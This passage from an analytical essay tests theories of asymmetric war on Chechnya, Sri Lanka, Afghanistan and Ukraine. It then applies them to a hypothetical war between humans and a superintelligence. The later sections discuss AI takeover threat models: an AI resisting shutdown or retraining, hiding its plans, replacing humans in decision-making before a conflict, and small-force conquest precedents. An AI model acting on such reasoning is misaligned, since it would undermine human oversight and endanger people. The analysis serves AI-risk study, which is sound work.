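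Despite that reversal, the war was still a direct attack on a direct defence under Arreguín-Toft's distinction between strategy and tactics. He calls the German blitzkrieg of the Second World War an indirect tactic in the service of a direct strategy, because its target was the enemy's army. The small groups in the jungle had the same target. A mismatch in strategy would have favoured the Tigers, but when both sides use a direct strategy, his theory predicts that the strong side will win quickly. It won in under three years, after more than twenty years of failure. The theory fits this war well, and it suggests that partial success can endanger insurgents, since a movement that wins territory may feel it has to defend it.

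On 19 May 2009 Rajapaksa announced victory and the death of the Tigers' leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran. The Diplomat's *How Sri Lanka Won the War* (2015) contrasts this decisive result with the record of much richer Western armies in Iraq and Afghanistan. Pinney's *Can the Sri Lanka Army be Described as a Counterinsurgency Force?* gives two death tolls for the final phase, 9,000 by the government's estimate and 40,000 according to a United Nations report. The Tigers had kept hundreds of thousands of civilians with them as they retreated, probably hoping that foreign governments would force a ceasefire, but the army kept shelling and no ceasefire came.

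West Point's Modern War Institute concludes from field research in Sri Lanka that brute force can bring lasting victory under certain conditions, if it isolates and kills an insurgency's senior leaders. Its researchers also think the Sri Lankan army learned a lot over three decades. Nobody can say how much of the victory came from that learning and how much from doubling the army's size, because both happened before the final campaign.

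Holding the conquered area has been costly. Sri Lanka still has one of the world's largest standing armies, although it has no land borders and no serious foreign enemy. E-International Relations' *Military Governance in Post-War Sri Lanka* argues that the army stays so large because it helps govern the mostly Tamil north and east. A foreign occupier might have decided this was too expensive, but Sri Lanka's government considers the land its own.

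### Afghanistan, 2001–2021

The United States attacked Afghanistan in October 2001 because the Taliban, the Islamist movement that governed most of the country, would not hand over the al-Qaeda leaders behind the September 11 attacks. The Taliban were holding front lines against a rival Afghan force, the Northern Alliance, which gave American aircraft clear targets. Kabul fell after five weeks, and Kandahar, the Taliban's last stronghold, fell in December. Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book uses his theory to explain how the United States won there in a few months when the Soviet Union had lost after ten years.

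Many Taliban leaders escaped to Pakistan and returned as guerrillas. They retook Kabul on 15 August 2021, so the 2001 victory had ended only the first phase of the war. The theory can explain that result too, since a conventional army was now fighting guerrillas. The years after 2009 fit the theory less well, because the United States sent up to 100,000 troops and tried to win over the population. By Arreguín-Toft's later classification, that approach should have brought a quick American win.

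The theory of war aims needs fewer adjustments. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) audited the reconstruction effort for Congress. SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025) describes how the United States originally aimed to dismantle al-Qaeda and stop terrorists from using Afghanistan as a haven. These aims soon grew into an attempt to build a stable democracy, with kinds of institutions the country had never had. The United States quickly removed the Taliban regime but failed at the part that depended on Afghans' cooperation, as Sullivan's scale would predict.

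The United States did better on its original aims. It killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, and nobody has launched an attack like that of September 2001 from Afghanistan since. But bin Laden's successor was living in Kabul when an American drone killed him in July 2022, so the country was still a haven.

Lack of resources does not explain the failure. Congress provided about $145 billion for reconstruction, more than the Marshall Plan for Europe after adjusting for inflation, and the United States spent another $763 billion on the fighting. Nearly $90 billion of the reconstruction money went to Afghan security forces. In July 2021 those forces had about 300,000 members on paper, against perhaps 75,000 Taliban, but collapsed within weeks as the Americans left.

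Resolve explains the American departure only in part. More than 2,450 American service members died in the Afghan war, less than 0.001 percent of the population. In Vietnam about 58,000 died from all causes, or 0.03 percent, a share nearly forty times as high. No American died in combat in Afghanistan between the withdrawal agreement of February 2020 and the bombing at Kabul airport in August 2021. Mack's theory describes a war that becomes too divisive to continue, but during the Afghan war the United States had no draft and no protest movement like that of the 1960s. Presidents of both parties decided that the war was no longer worth even a fairly small burden.

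The Afghan government had far more at stake, and tens of thousands of its soldiers and police had died. It still collapsed before the Americans had finished leaving. A side's stake may not matter much if its soldiers expect their own government to fall, because they then have little reason to risk their lives for it.

Local allies helped Russia in Chechnya but did the United States considerable harm in Afghanistan. SIGAR concludes that American alliances with corrupt and abusive strongmen strengthened the insurgency. Some of these men told the Americans that their personal rivals were Taliban. An occupier that depends on local people to identify its enemies also depends on their honesty. In Chechnya, many of Kadyrov's men had fought beside the rebels, so they knew whom to look for, and they had good reason to find them.

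Many of the former officials SIGAR interviewed concluded that success may never have been possible, whatever the strategy or resources. But they said this after the collapse, and officials who worked on a failed programme have a reason to believe nobody could have made it work.

Evidence from during the war is more reliable. According to Defense One (2025), SIGAR's acting head, Gene Aloise, told reporters that its quarterly reports had recorded a growing number of districts falling to the Taliban, and that anyone could have predicted the future from them. The reports did show that the Taliban were gaining ground, but they could not show when the government would fall, and the speed of its collapse surprised nearly everyone in Washington.

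### Russia and Ukraine since 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. It had about 144 million people and, by the count of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, 900,000 active troops. Ukraine had about 41 million people and 197,000 troops. Arreguín-Toft's measure gives

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\times 144\ \text{million}\times 900{,}000}{41\ \text{million}\times 197{,}000}\approx 8$$

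which is above his cut-off of 5. Russian armoured columns drove towards Kyiv and other cities, and Ukraine's army tried to stop them. A direct attack on a direct defence should have brought Russia a quick victory, and many Western officials expected one. Russia gave up its drive on Kyiv within six weeks. That autumn it lost most of what it had taken in the Kharkiv region, and then the city of Kherson.

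The prediction also fails under a different measure of power. On Beckley's wealth-based index, Russia's advantage before the war was more than 20 to 1. But Russia invaded with at most 190,000 troops, about as many as Ukraine had in its whole active army, and it had not prepared them for a long fight. Both sides then mobilized, and Ukraine's forces grew much faster.

| | Russia | Ukraine | Ratio after halving Russia's total |
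|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 144 million people, 900,000 troops | 41 million people, 197,000 troops | 8 to 1 |
| End of 2022 | 144 million people, about 1.2 million troops | 41 million people, about 700,000 troops | 3 to 1 |

Millions of Ukrainians had fled or were living under Russian occupation by then. If only 30 million people remained under Ukrainian control, the second ratio would be about 4 to 1, still below the cut-off.

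Arreguín-Toft might therefore have left this war out. His article excludes the few wars in which the ratio of forces moved dramatically towards equality. This rule makes his sample more uniform, but it could remove wars in which a weak side saved itself by mobilizing or finding allies. A government predicting how a weaker neighbour will respond to an invasion needs those cases in the sample.

Sullivan's theory does not explain the war in Ukraine much better. Russia first tried to replace the Ukrainian government, an aim that strong states usually achieve when they use ground troops. When that failed, it concentrated on taking land in the south and east. This is almost purely a brute-force aim, since it may not require the defenders' consent, but Russia still has to beat their army to achieve it. Russia has held roughly a fifth of Ukraine for most of the war but has not captured all the regions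 it claims.

By early December 2026 Russia was no closer to a decisive victory. Meduza's *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle* (2026) reports that an autumn offensive around Dobropillia, a small town in the Donetsk region, failed to break through. Both armies were ready to send more reserves there, and the Trump administration was brokering another round of peace talks.

*The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026) records a net loss of territory for Russia in the last week of November, the sixth weekly loss in a row and the smallest of the six. It gives an 80 to 95 percent chance that Russia's offensive in the Donbas has run out of strength. The war could continue even if that offensive ends.

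Russia has also kept bombing cities and power stations far behind the front. Noonan (2026), in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 2, 2026*, writes that the Kremlin had publicly accepted the risk that these strikes would endanger foreign embassies. Arreguín-Toft's theory fits the bombing better. It predicts that attacks on civilians will not defeat a country defending itself with a regular army, and so far they have not.

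### Ukrainian resistance and outside aid

Ukraine has had more foreign help than almost any weaker side in the datasets. By the Kiel Institute's count, the United States and European donors had allocated about €250 billion by the spring of 2025, more than Ukraine's entire annual output before the war. A supporter of the power view could say that Russia has in effect been fighting a much richer coalition. The timing of the aid helps separate its effect from that of Ukraine's own resistance.

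Ukraine won the battle for Kyiv before most of the Western aid arrived. It already had Western anti-tank missiles, American intelligence and eight years of Western training, which helped. But a 2022 study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, attributed the victory mainly to the massed fire of two Ukrainian artillery brigades, which used Soviet-designed guns. Much of the later aid resulted from Ukraine's resistance, because many Western governments sent heavy weapons only once they saw that Ukraine would survive.

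Ukraine could not have fought for more than four years on its own stocks. When the US Congress held up an aid package in the winter of 2023–24, Ukrainian gunners ran short of shells and Russia captured the town of Avdiivka, but the front moved only slowly. After the United States stopped approving major new aid in 2025, European countries replaced much of it, and Ukraine kept fighting.

Sponsors can also hold a weaker side back. Hill (2026), writing in the strongly pro-Ukrainian newsletter *Ukraine Update*, describes Ukrainian strikes on Russian oil refineries that led to fuel rationing in Russia. In September and again in October, President Trump asked Ukraine to stop the strikes. Ukraine paused them for about two weeks in the second half of October and then resumed. It could resume against its most powerful backer's wishes partly because it now makes many of its own long-range drones.

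Resolve explains Ukraine's side of the war better than Russia's. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in January 2026 that up to 325,000 Russian soldiers had died. That is about 0.23 percent of Russia's population, more than seven times the share of Americans who died in Vietnam, and Russia had not given up. Putin's government imprisons people who protest against the war, and he may see it as vital to Russia or to his own survival. If he does, Mack's theory does not apply, because it covers only great powers with little at stake.

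### How the explanations did

The table scores each explanation against the result, splitting the wars in Chechnya and Afghanistan into two phases. "Unclear" means the explanation made no firm prediction. Someone else could reasonably score several entries differently.

| | Chechnya 1994–96 | Chechnya 1999–2009 | Sri Lanka 2006–09 | Afghanistan 2001 | Afghanistan 2002–21 | Ukraine so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
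| Resolve | Right | Partly right | Unclear | Unclear | Partly right | Partly right |
| Strategy | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| War aims | Unclear | Unclear | Right | Right | Right | Mostly wrong |
| Occupation costs | Right | Right | Unclear | Unclear | Right | Unclear |
| Power | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Partly right |

The occupation explanation has no wrong entries, but it predicts little about wars between armies that can see each other. It is strongest in Chechnya, where Lyall's comparison of searches isolates the effect of local knowledge. The strategy explanation makes the most definite predictions, so it has more chances to be wrong. Its failure in Ukraine is stronger evidence against it than its failure in Russia's first war in Chechnya, which depends on a doubtful classification. The prediction for that war would be right if we counted it as a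 conventional army fighting guerrillas.

The power explanation fits whenever the strong side used much more of its strength than before, as Russia did in 1999 and Sri Lanka after 2005. Both governments were willing to do so because they thought they had a great deal at stake, so these victories are also evidence that the stronger side's resolve matters. The war-aims explanation works best for Afghanistan, where the aim changed during the war, and cannot explain Chechnya, where the aim stayed the same.

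Even a perfect score would prove little. Suppose that each of the five explanations were no better than a coin toss. Any one of them would have a 1 in 16 chance of being right about all four wars, and the chance that at least one of them would be is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^5 \approx 0.28$$

if their errors are independent. The flexible labels make a lucky score more likely still, since whoever fills in the table already knows how three of the wars ended.

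The choice of wars also biases the result. This section leaves out wars in which every explanation predicts an easy win for the strong side, because they cannot help distinguish between the explanations. As a result, power appears to matter less than it would in a random sample. Two of the four wars involve Russia, and all four took place after 1980. *Paths to Victory* (Paul, Clarke and colleagues, 2013) divides insurgencies into phases in the same way but covers 71 of them, which avoids some of these problems. Its sample still contains only insurgencies, so it would exclude a case like the Ukrainian army's defence of Kyiv.

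## Whether the findings apply to a war between humans and a superintelligence

Humans fought on both sides of every war in the datasets, from Omdurman to Ukraine. People who write about a possible war with a superintelligence rarely use this research, and hardly any of them discuss guerrilla wars. They have mostly debated whether much greater intelligence would be enough to win. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, is a partial exception, but its guerrillas are poorly coordinated AIs that could still disrupt a human government.

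### Whether intelligence brings power

AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI risk, argues that intelligence, meaning any trait that helps in making good decisions, "confers a kind of power". On this view, humans would defeat the world's chimpanzees even if the chimpanzees united and matched us in number, and a superintelligence could defeat humans for similar reasons. "We don't know how, exactly", the site says, but it compares the problem to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen. Anyone who could predict his moves would play as well as he does, but it is still easy to predict that he will win. According to the site, this reasoning works only where there are many possible strategies to search through, a condition the real world easily meets.

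Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are more certain. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Zweibelson 2026, *Strong Artificial Intelligence*). The book includes a story about how this might happen, but they write in its *Resources for Part II* that the story "isn't a prediction". They are confident of the outcome without claiming to know how it would happen, just as one can be confident that Carlsen will win a chess game without predicting his moves.

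The comparison with Carlsen is reasonable, but it leaves out his long record of winning and the fact that he starts each game with as many pieces as his opponent. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel imagines a superintelligence playing chess with only its king and pawns. He thinks even a weak player would beat it, and some positions do have no winning move. In StarCraft, a computer game of economic and military strategy, he thinks a 30-second head start would let the best human players beat a superintelligence consistently. But Hoel assumes a superintelligence that is alone and starts with almost nothing, so his argument is much weaker against an AI that already runs factories or armies.

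In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) doubts that humans owe their power to individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of that difference comes from knowledge that people have shared and accumulated. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of his time, worked on it. We should therefore not expect an AI somewhat smarter than a person to outdo a whole society.

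Grace concedes that AIs may be better than humans at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating. She also thinks that AIs with the combined ability of a million modern civilizations probably could take over. Her argument is therefore weaker for a superintelligence than for systems slightly above human level. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that her objections have already been answered or disappear if the case for AI risk is stated slightly differently.

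The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also separate intelligence from power in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings, and argue that humans have gained it through technology while their brains stayed much the same, and would keep gaining it with AI tools. This is a good reason to compare a superintelligence with humans who have advanced AI of their own, but it assumes that those tools would keep working for the humans.

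In *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, published in The New Atlantis, Adam Elkus objects that only the humans suffer from friction in stories about an AI takeover. Friction is the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for everything that goes wrong when a plan is put into practice, especially because of other people. Vladimir Putin, for example, planned the invasion of Ukraine with a few advisers, and his subordinates gave him the reports he wanted to hear. An AI that relied on human informants would probably have some of the same trouble. One that could gather information through its own sensors and copies would have less, because it would not depend on frightened officials.

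The most detailed sceptical study comes from RAND, and Michael Vermeer, who led it, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed". They found that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but they could not rule out extinction by pandemics or climate change. They concluded that, to cause extinction, an AI would need to have it as an objective, control the relevant physical systems, get human help while hiding its plan, and keep operating after society collapsed.

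Vermeer ends by accepting that extinction by AI is "not absurd", which is less reassuring than the study's starting hypothesis. Defeating humans would also take much less than driving them extinct. The Mahdists lost their state at Omdurman, but most Sudanese survived.

### Stakes and staying power

Assuming the AI is already the stronger side, we can test each condition that has helped weaker sides win to see whether it would apply to humans.

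Mack's theory applies only when the strong side can survive losing. A superintelligence might not survive, because the humans could switch it off or retrain it if they won. Goldstein points out that an AI has a reason to resist an off-switch whatever its goals, because it cannot pursue them once it is off. He adds that the two sides would struggle to compromise over an off-switch, since any AI that accepts one becomes weaker in every later dispute. The war would then be total for both sides, as in Sri Lanka, and the humans would have no advantage in resolve.

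An AI with secure control of most of the world might not care about the last human strongholds, in which case its stake in the war would be small. Grace argues that conquest is a poor way to achieve most goals. She would like some good romance, for example, but taking over the universe would be an absurdly wasteful way to get it. An AI might reason the same way and leave stubborn humans alone.

But the strong side's small stake helps the weak side only if the strong side's losses in the war would exceed that stake. In the earlier model of endurance, the strong side gave up after 5 years. If machines did its fighting and its yearly losses fell from 2 to 0.1, it could continue for 100 years with the same stake. Goldstein leaves AIs far stronger than humans out of his analysis for this reason. He writes that models of strategic conflict do not apply to humans who step on anthills.

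An AI might also be more patient than any army, which would matter because guerrillas have usually counted on their enemy tiring first. A comment under *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to Vermeer's team, points out that an AI would be in no hurry once humans had lost control.

### Who could make it stop

France left Algeria because French voters and politicians wanted to leave. A superintelligence would have no voters, conscripts or bereaved families, and if it consisted of many copies with the same goals, it might have no faction that wanted peace.

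The AI side might not be so united, though. Goldstein's analysis covers a single agent, a swarm of identical ones, and a government or corporation made up of different AIs. If the AIs wanted different things, some might decide that their losses in the war were too great. Portugal's dictatorship had no free elections either, but a split in its elite still helped to end its colonial wars. Goldstein suggests building AIs with a wide range of designs to make it harder for them to act together.

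Humans could also act as the domestic opposition, because as long as AIs act through companies, armies and ministries, people inside those organizations might be able to stop them. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends that organizations track how many humans remain in "decisive coalitions", the groups whose agreement settles a decision, and keep the expertise needed to reclaim decisions from AI. People inside these organizations would have the most influence before a war, while the AI still needed their approval, so an AI that expected a war would have good reason to replace them before it began.

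### An AI that needs people

The most important condition is probably whether the AI needs people, because that determines whether its aim is coercive or can be achieved by brute force. Sullivan found that major powers usually achieve brute-force aims and usually fail to achieve coercive ones. An AI that relies on people to mine, build and repair has a coercive aim, since it succeeds only if they keep working. An AI that can do all this itself may want only land and energy, which it could take by force without anyone's cooperation.

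In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes what AI systems would need to survive without people. They would have to be integrated with mines, factories, chip plants and robots so completely that they could keep growing in number without human labour, mental or physical. If a plague killed everyone, they could still maintain and repair themselves.

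AI is a long way from being able to do without people. AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, points out that people run the power stations and make the spare parts. The specialized chips that run AI last about five to seven years. Replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, with only a few important firms at each step, and much of the knowledge exists only in engineers' heads. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

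Robots cannot yet replace human workers. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024, most of them built to repeat a narrow range of tasks, while hundreds of millions of people work in manufacturing. Even data centres, which look highly automated, need a lot of repair. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Software handled nearly all the interruptions without much human help, but people still had to fix or replace the broken machines.

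Goldstein's version of the bargaining model can be used to estimate what this dependence is worth to humans. If the AI wins a war with probability *p* and the war destroys a share *d* of everything the two sides are fighting over, the AI can expect

$$p(1-d)$$

from fighting, and it will accept any deal that gives it more. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, the AI has the same chance of winning in both columns. The war destroys much more of what the AI wants in the first, because the AI needs the people and industries that would be lost.

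| | AI needs people | AI does not need people |
|---|---|---|
| AI's chance of winning | 95% | 95% |
| Share destroyed by war | 50% | 2% |
| AI's expected share from war | 47.5% | 93.1% |
| Most that humans could keep in a deal | 52.5% | 6.9% |

Humans who would almost certainly lose a war could still keep about half of everything in the first case, but very little in the second. Goldstein designed his analysis for AIs of roughly human-level power, but this part also applies to a stronger AI, as long as it would lose something by fighting.

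A deal made while an AI still depends on humans might not last until it is self-sufficient, because the AI could demand new terms every year as its dependence shrank. Goldstein calls this a power shift and warns that it can lead the declining side to attack while it still has a chance, or the rising side to strike first because it expects that attack.

### Whether dependence would protect people

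A coercive aim is harder to achieve, but some conquerors have managed it, as Germany did in occupied France. An AI that needed electricity and chips would be more like Germany than like the United States in Iraq, because a power station works just as well if its staff resent whoever controls it.

The AI might not have to threaten anyone. People already run power grids and chip factories for wages, and they would probably continue as long as they were paid and did not know that a hostile AI benefited. To strike, they would have to recognize the danger, agree about it and give up their income. The workers of the Ruhr did all this in 1923 with their government's support, and still lost within nine months.

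On the other side, AI Impacts argues that an AI would have to win over everyone with the relevant skills, in many countries, which is much harder than persuading a few chosen people. Skilled work is also hard to extract by force. An occupier can count the coal that leaves a mine, but may not be able to tell whether an engineer really can't fix a machine or is only pretending. A superintelligence might be better at spotting the pretense than the Germans were, but only if it already understood the work well enough to judge it.

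Dependence also protects only the people the AI needs. The AI could have a coercive aim towards engineers and electricians and a brute-force aim towards everyone else. The two groups would be hard to separate, because engineers need food, medicine and a functioning society, and many would stop cooperating if the AI attacked their families. But this protection would weaken gradually as the AI needed fewer people.

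AI Impacts gives another reason to think that the dependence will last. An AI with long-term goals would be taking an enormous risk if it killed everyone before testing whether it could make chips and run a power grid by itself. Such tests would be far easier for humans to notice than a hidden motive. AI Impacts admits that the argument does not cover an AI that doesn't care about its own survival, but such an AI would also have less reason to seek power.

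The weakness in this argument is that humans want to automate these industries themselves. Companies are already trying to build general-purpose robots and factories that need fewer workers, so an AI could let humans pay for most of the tests of whether it can manage without them, and run those tests in public. People would then know that it could, but not what it intended to do. An AI's present dependence on people is therefore good evidence that a superintelligence would lose a great deal by attacking them soon, but poor evidence about what would happen after a few decades of automation.

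An AI that no longer needed people would still have to defeat them. Russia has not managed to defeat Ukraine, even with an almost purely brute-force aim. The high success rate Sullivan found for such aims also depends on using ground forces, so the AI would need an army of machines or of people willing to fight for it. But an AI that could build and repair its own factories could probably also build an army.

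### Finding the people who resist

Weak sides have often survived because the strong side could not tell fighters from civilians. No occupier has had enough analysts to use all the information it collected. A superintelligence would not have that limit, and could read messages, watch cameras and question millions of people in their own languages at the same time.

A superintelligence would still be limited by what its information contains. Elkus describes how people change their behaviour once a system monitors them. Drivers for Uber and Lyft, for instance, coordinated to trick the companies' software into raising prices, and much of the internet's traffic data comes from fake users. Grace notes that some tasks have little room for improvement. Weather is chaotic, so even a far more intelligent forecaster probably could not predict it much further ahead than people can. A villager who has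 told nobody his plans may be similarly hard to predict.

In the earlier example of a city with 2 million people and 2,000 insurgents, a system that wrongly flagged 1 percent of innocent people produced a list that was 92 percent innocent. If better analysis cut those false alarms to 0.01 percent, the list would contain 1,800 insurgents and about 200 innocent people, making it 10 percent innocent. An AI could then arrest everyone listed with little risk of turning the city against it. But if the errors come from missing information, better analysis alone cannot reduce them that far.

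An attacker needs to tell fighters from civilians only if it wants to spare the civilians.

### Whether it would hold back

North Vietnam survived partly because the United States was unwilling to destroy it. Goldstein thinks a war between humans and AIs would be especially hard to limit. He represents the choice with a game in which each side fights either a limited war or a total one. Each gets 0.4 if both limit themselves and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side does, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. If *q* is the chance that the opponent will hold back, a side does better by holding back when

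$$0.4q > 0.3q + 0.1(1-q)$$

which is true if *q* is more than a half. Both sides would prefer a limited war, but each will fight one only if it thinks the other probably will too.

Human enemies often rely on what Schelling called focal points, obvious lines that each expects the other to respect, such as a river, a border or the difference between soldiers and civilians. Most work because both sides have something similar to lose. An AI might have no cities or civilians, so humans could not offer to spare them in return for the AI sparing theirs. Its data centres might be inside human cities, which would also make it hard for humans to hold back. Goldstein suggests creating some symmetry, for example by giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica.

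Restraint can also come from a side's values. Values as well as reciprocity led American leaders to reject destroying North Vietnam. Grace argues that AIs trained to have human goals might end up with values close to ours, much as image generators learned to draw convincing faces without being told to include a nose. An AI like that could be hostile to a human government and still refuse to kill civilians. But she accepts that training might instead produce an AI that only pretends to share our values and whose real values could be almost anything. Nobody can tell from the history of war which outcome to expect, because it depends on how well the training works.

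### Refuge and sponsors

Humans have the advantage of living almost everywhere. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But his argument is about extinction. Guerrillas use a refuge to rest, rearm and return, while scattered survivors without industry might have no way to threaten the AI again. Mountains and forests also offer less protection from an enemy willing to search for decades.

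Outside help is harder to imagine in a war between AI and humanity, because every friendly state would already be involved. The obvious source is other advanced AI systems, if any remained loyal to humans. They could supply weapons, intelligence and technical skill, much as France supplied the American rebels.

*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* makes the opposing argument. It discusses an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin doubted that a hostile AI's tools would be enough to kill everyone, partly because humans would have new defences. The response argues that AIs would be making those defences. Humans would be like rebels whose only arms supplier secretly worked for the government, because in *AI 2027*, the scenario under discussion, the best AIs are all allied with one another and could choose not to produce any defence that would stop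 them.

A rival AI might also be a dangerous ally. Zweibelson, a military theorist, opens his article with an imagined war in 2030 between an American and a Chinese AI. Neither is allowed to harm humans directly, but within hours they destroy each other and nearly all modern technology, leaving people roughly where they were in the seventeenth century. Human sponsors have their own aims too. Another AI's help could be decisive, but only if its goals were closer to humans' goals than to those of the AI that humans were fighting.

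### From a gap in resources to a gap in intelligence

All the evidence on asymmetric wars comes from wars between groups of humans, who were about equally intelligent. The research shows how much differences in population, money and weapons mattered, but it cannot show how much a large difference in intelligence would matter.

A simple model makes the problem clear. Suppose that the strong side's chance of winning, *P*, depends on its material advantage *m* and its advantage in intelligence *i*:

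$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a + bm + ci$$

In every recorded war *i* is close to zero, so the last term disappears and any value of *c* fits the data equally well. The strong side won 71.5 percent of the wars in Arreguín-Toft's book. If an AI had the material advantage of a typical strong side in those wars and an intelligence advantage of 5 on an invented scale, its chance of winning would depend on *c*, which nobody has measured.

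| Value of *c* | Chance of winning with equal intelligence | Chance of winning with *i* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| 0.2 | 71.5% | 87% |
| 1 | 71.5% | 99.7% |

Anyone who takes comfort from Vietnam is assuming that *c* is small. Treating the strong side's usual success as proof that a superintelligence would win is also an extrapolation, because that success came from armies and money.

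The historical record may make humans' chances look too good. Many strong sides lost because they underestimated their opponents or chose the wrong strategy. In the earlier example of a government choosing which wars to fight, half of its coercive wars failed because it misjudged their cost. With perfect estimates, it would have fought only the wars it could win at an acceptable cost, and it would have won them all with the same number of soldiers.

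A superintelligence would presumably make fewer such mistakes, but it could not avoid them all. Governments misjudge wars partly because their opponents hide how determined they are, and even a superintelligence could not uncover a secret that had left no trace. Goldstein adds that humans and AIs have never fought a war, so neither side would have past results to learn from. He expects the two sides to analyse the available evidence differently, making them more likely to disagree about who would win.

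Comparisons outside war do include large differences in intelligence, but they are hard to interpret. The chimpanzees in AISafety.info's comparison lack language and technology as well as human reasoning. Grace replies with elephants, which "have not in any sense won over gnats", but elephants have never tried to. Humans have fought insects deliberately, with mixed results. The United States eliminated the screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat living animals, by releasing huge numbers of sterile males, and the campaign then pushed the species back as far as Panama. The flies have since spread north again. Humans used their intelligence to find a method that no insect could have understood or resisted, but the campaign took decades, and its gains lasted only while people kept up the effort.

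Grace also compares humans with one another. People with an IQ of 130 seem to earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world". She argues that the range of human ability is often wide, in response to the objection that humans are too alike for these gaps to tell us much about a superintelligence. In chess, about 2,000 rating points separate the best players from the worst, and the gap between amateur play and random moves may be no larger. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997.

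This is a fair warning against assuming that anything smarter than a human must be vastly smarter. The figures on income are weaker evidence about war, because they come from societies with laws, where a clever person cannot simply take what others own. Chess does not support the sceptical case much either, because computers kept improving after they passed the best humans, and no human now has a realistic chance against the best programs in a game that starts with equal pieces.

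Some military writers doubt that the word "war" would fit. Zweibelson argues that theories of war's unchanging nature suit humans fighting humans but become unreliable once machines think about conflict in ways their designers cannot follow. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* also raises the possibility that war could move beyond what humans have known. Humans could lose control of their future without a battle if governments and companies handed their decisions to AI one at a time until they could no longer take them back. A list of wars would leave this out, just as it leaves out King Prempeh's surrender to the British.

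## If the AI begins as the materially weaker side

A newly built AI would have no territory, army or population, so by the usual measures it would be the weaker side. Arreguín-Toft's ratio would be infinite, because it divides by the weaker side's population and armed forces. Evidence that weaker sides often win is therefore encouraging for humans if the AI already runs factories and armies, but worrying if it is new.

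The earlier model of intelligence and power roughly shows how much this reversal matters. If the AI were no smarter than its opponents and had the resources of a typical weak side in Arreguín-Toft's book, it would win 28.5 percent of the time. In the table, the AI has the same invented advantage in intelligence as before (*i* = 5).

| Value of *c* | AI's chance as the strong side | AI's chance as the weak side |
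|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.5% | 28.5% |
| 0.2 | 87% | 52% |
| 1 | 99.7% | 98% |

Starting with few material resources hardly hurts the AI if intelligence matters a lot in war, but hurts it a great deal if intelligence matters little. In the second case, the last column overstates the AI's chances, because a typical weak side had at least some soldiers.

The 28.5 percent also includes many victories of a kind that would not give an AI control. Weak sides that beat a great power mostly did so by making a foreign army withdraw, and humans have nowhere to withdraw to. An AI that only wanted people to leave it running might win in roughly the way the Algerians did. One that wanted to rule would have to overthrow governments. By the estimates given earlier, rebels do this in between a tenth and a third of civil wars, and they are trying to take over only one country.

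### Kokotajlo's three conquerors

Small groups have sometimes taken over much larger societies, though the best-known cases happened long before 1800, when the datasets begin. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) uses three of them to argue that an AI could do the same. Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, was responding to the view that an AI starting with almost nothing would need godlike technology to overpower the rest of the world.

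Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he and his allies captured Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, which had more than 200,000 inhabitants. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its ruler hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, sometimes from enemies with more cannons.

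All three had a tiny fraction of their opponents' resources and knew little about the places they attacked. They also fought their own countrymen. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him.

Kokotajlo accepts that better technology helped, but doubts that it was enough. He does not think 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He guesses that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had practised. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. He concludes that an AI with a similarly modest advantage might take over "in mildly favorable circumstances", perhaps without any new physical technology.

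### Who captured Tenochtitlan

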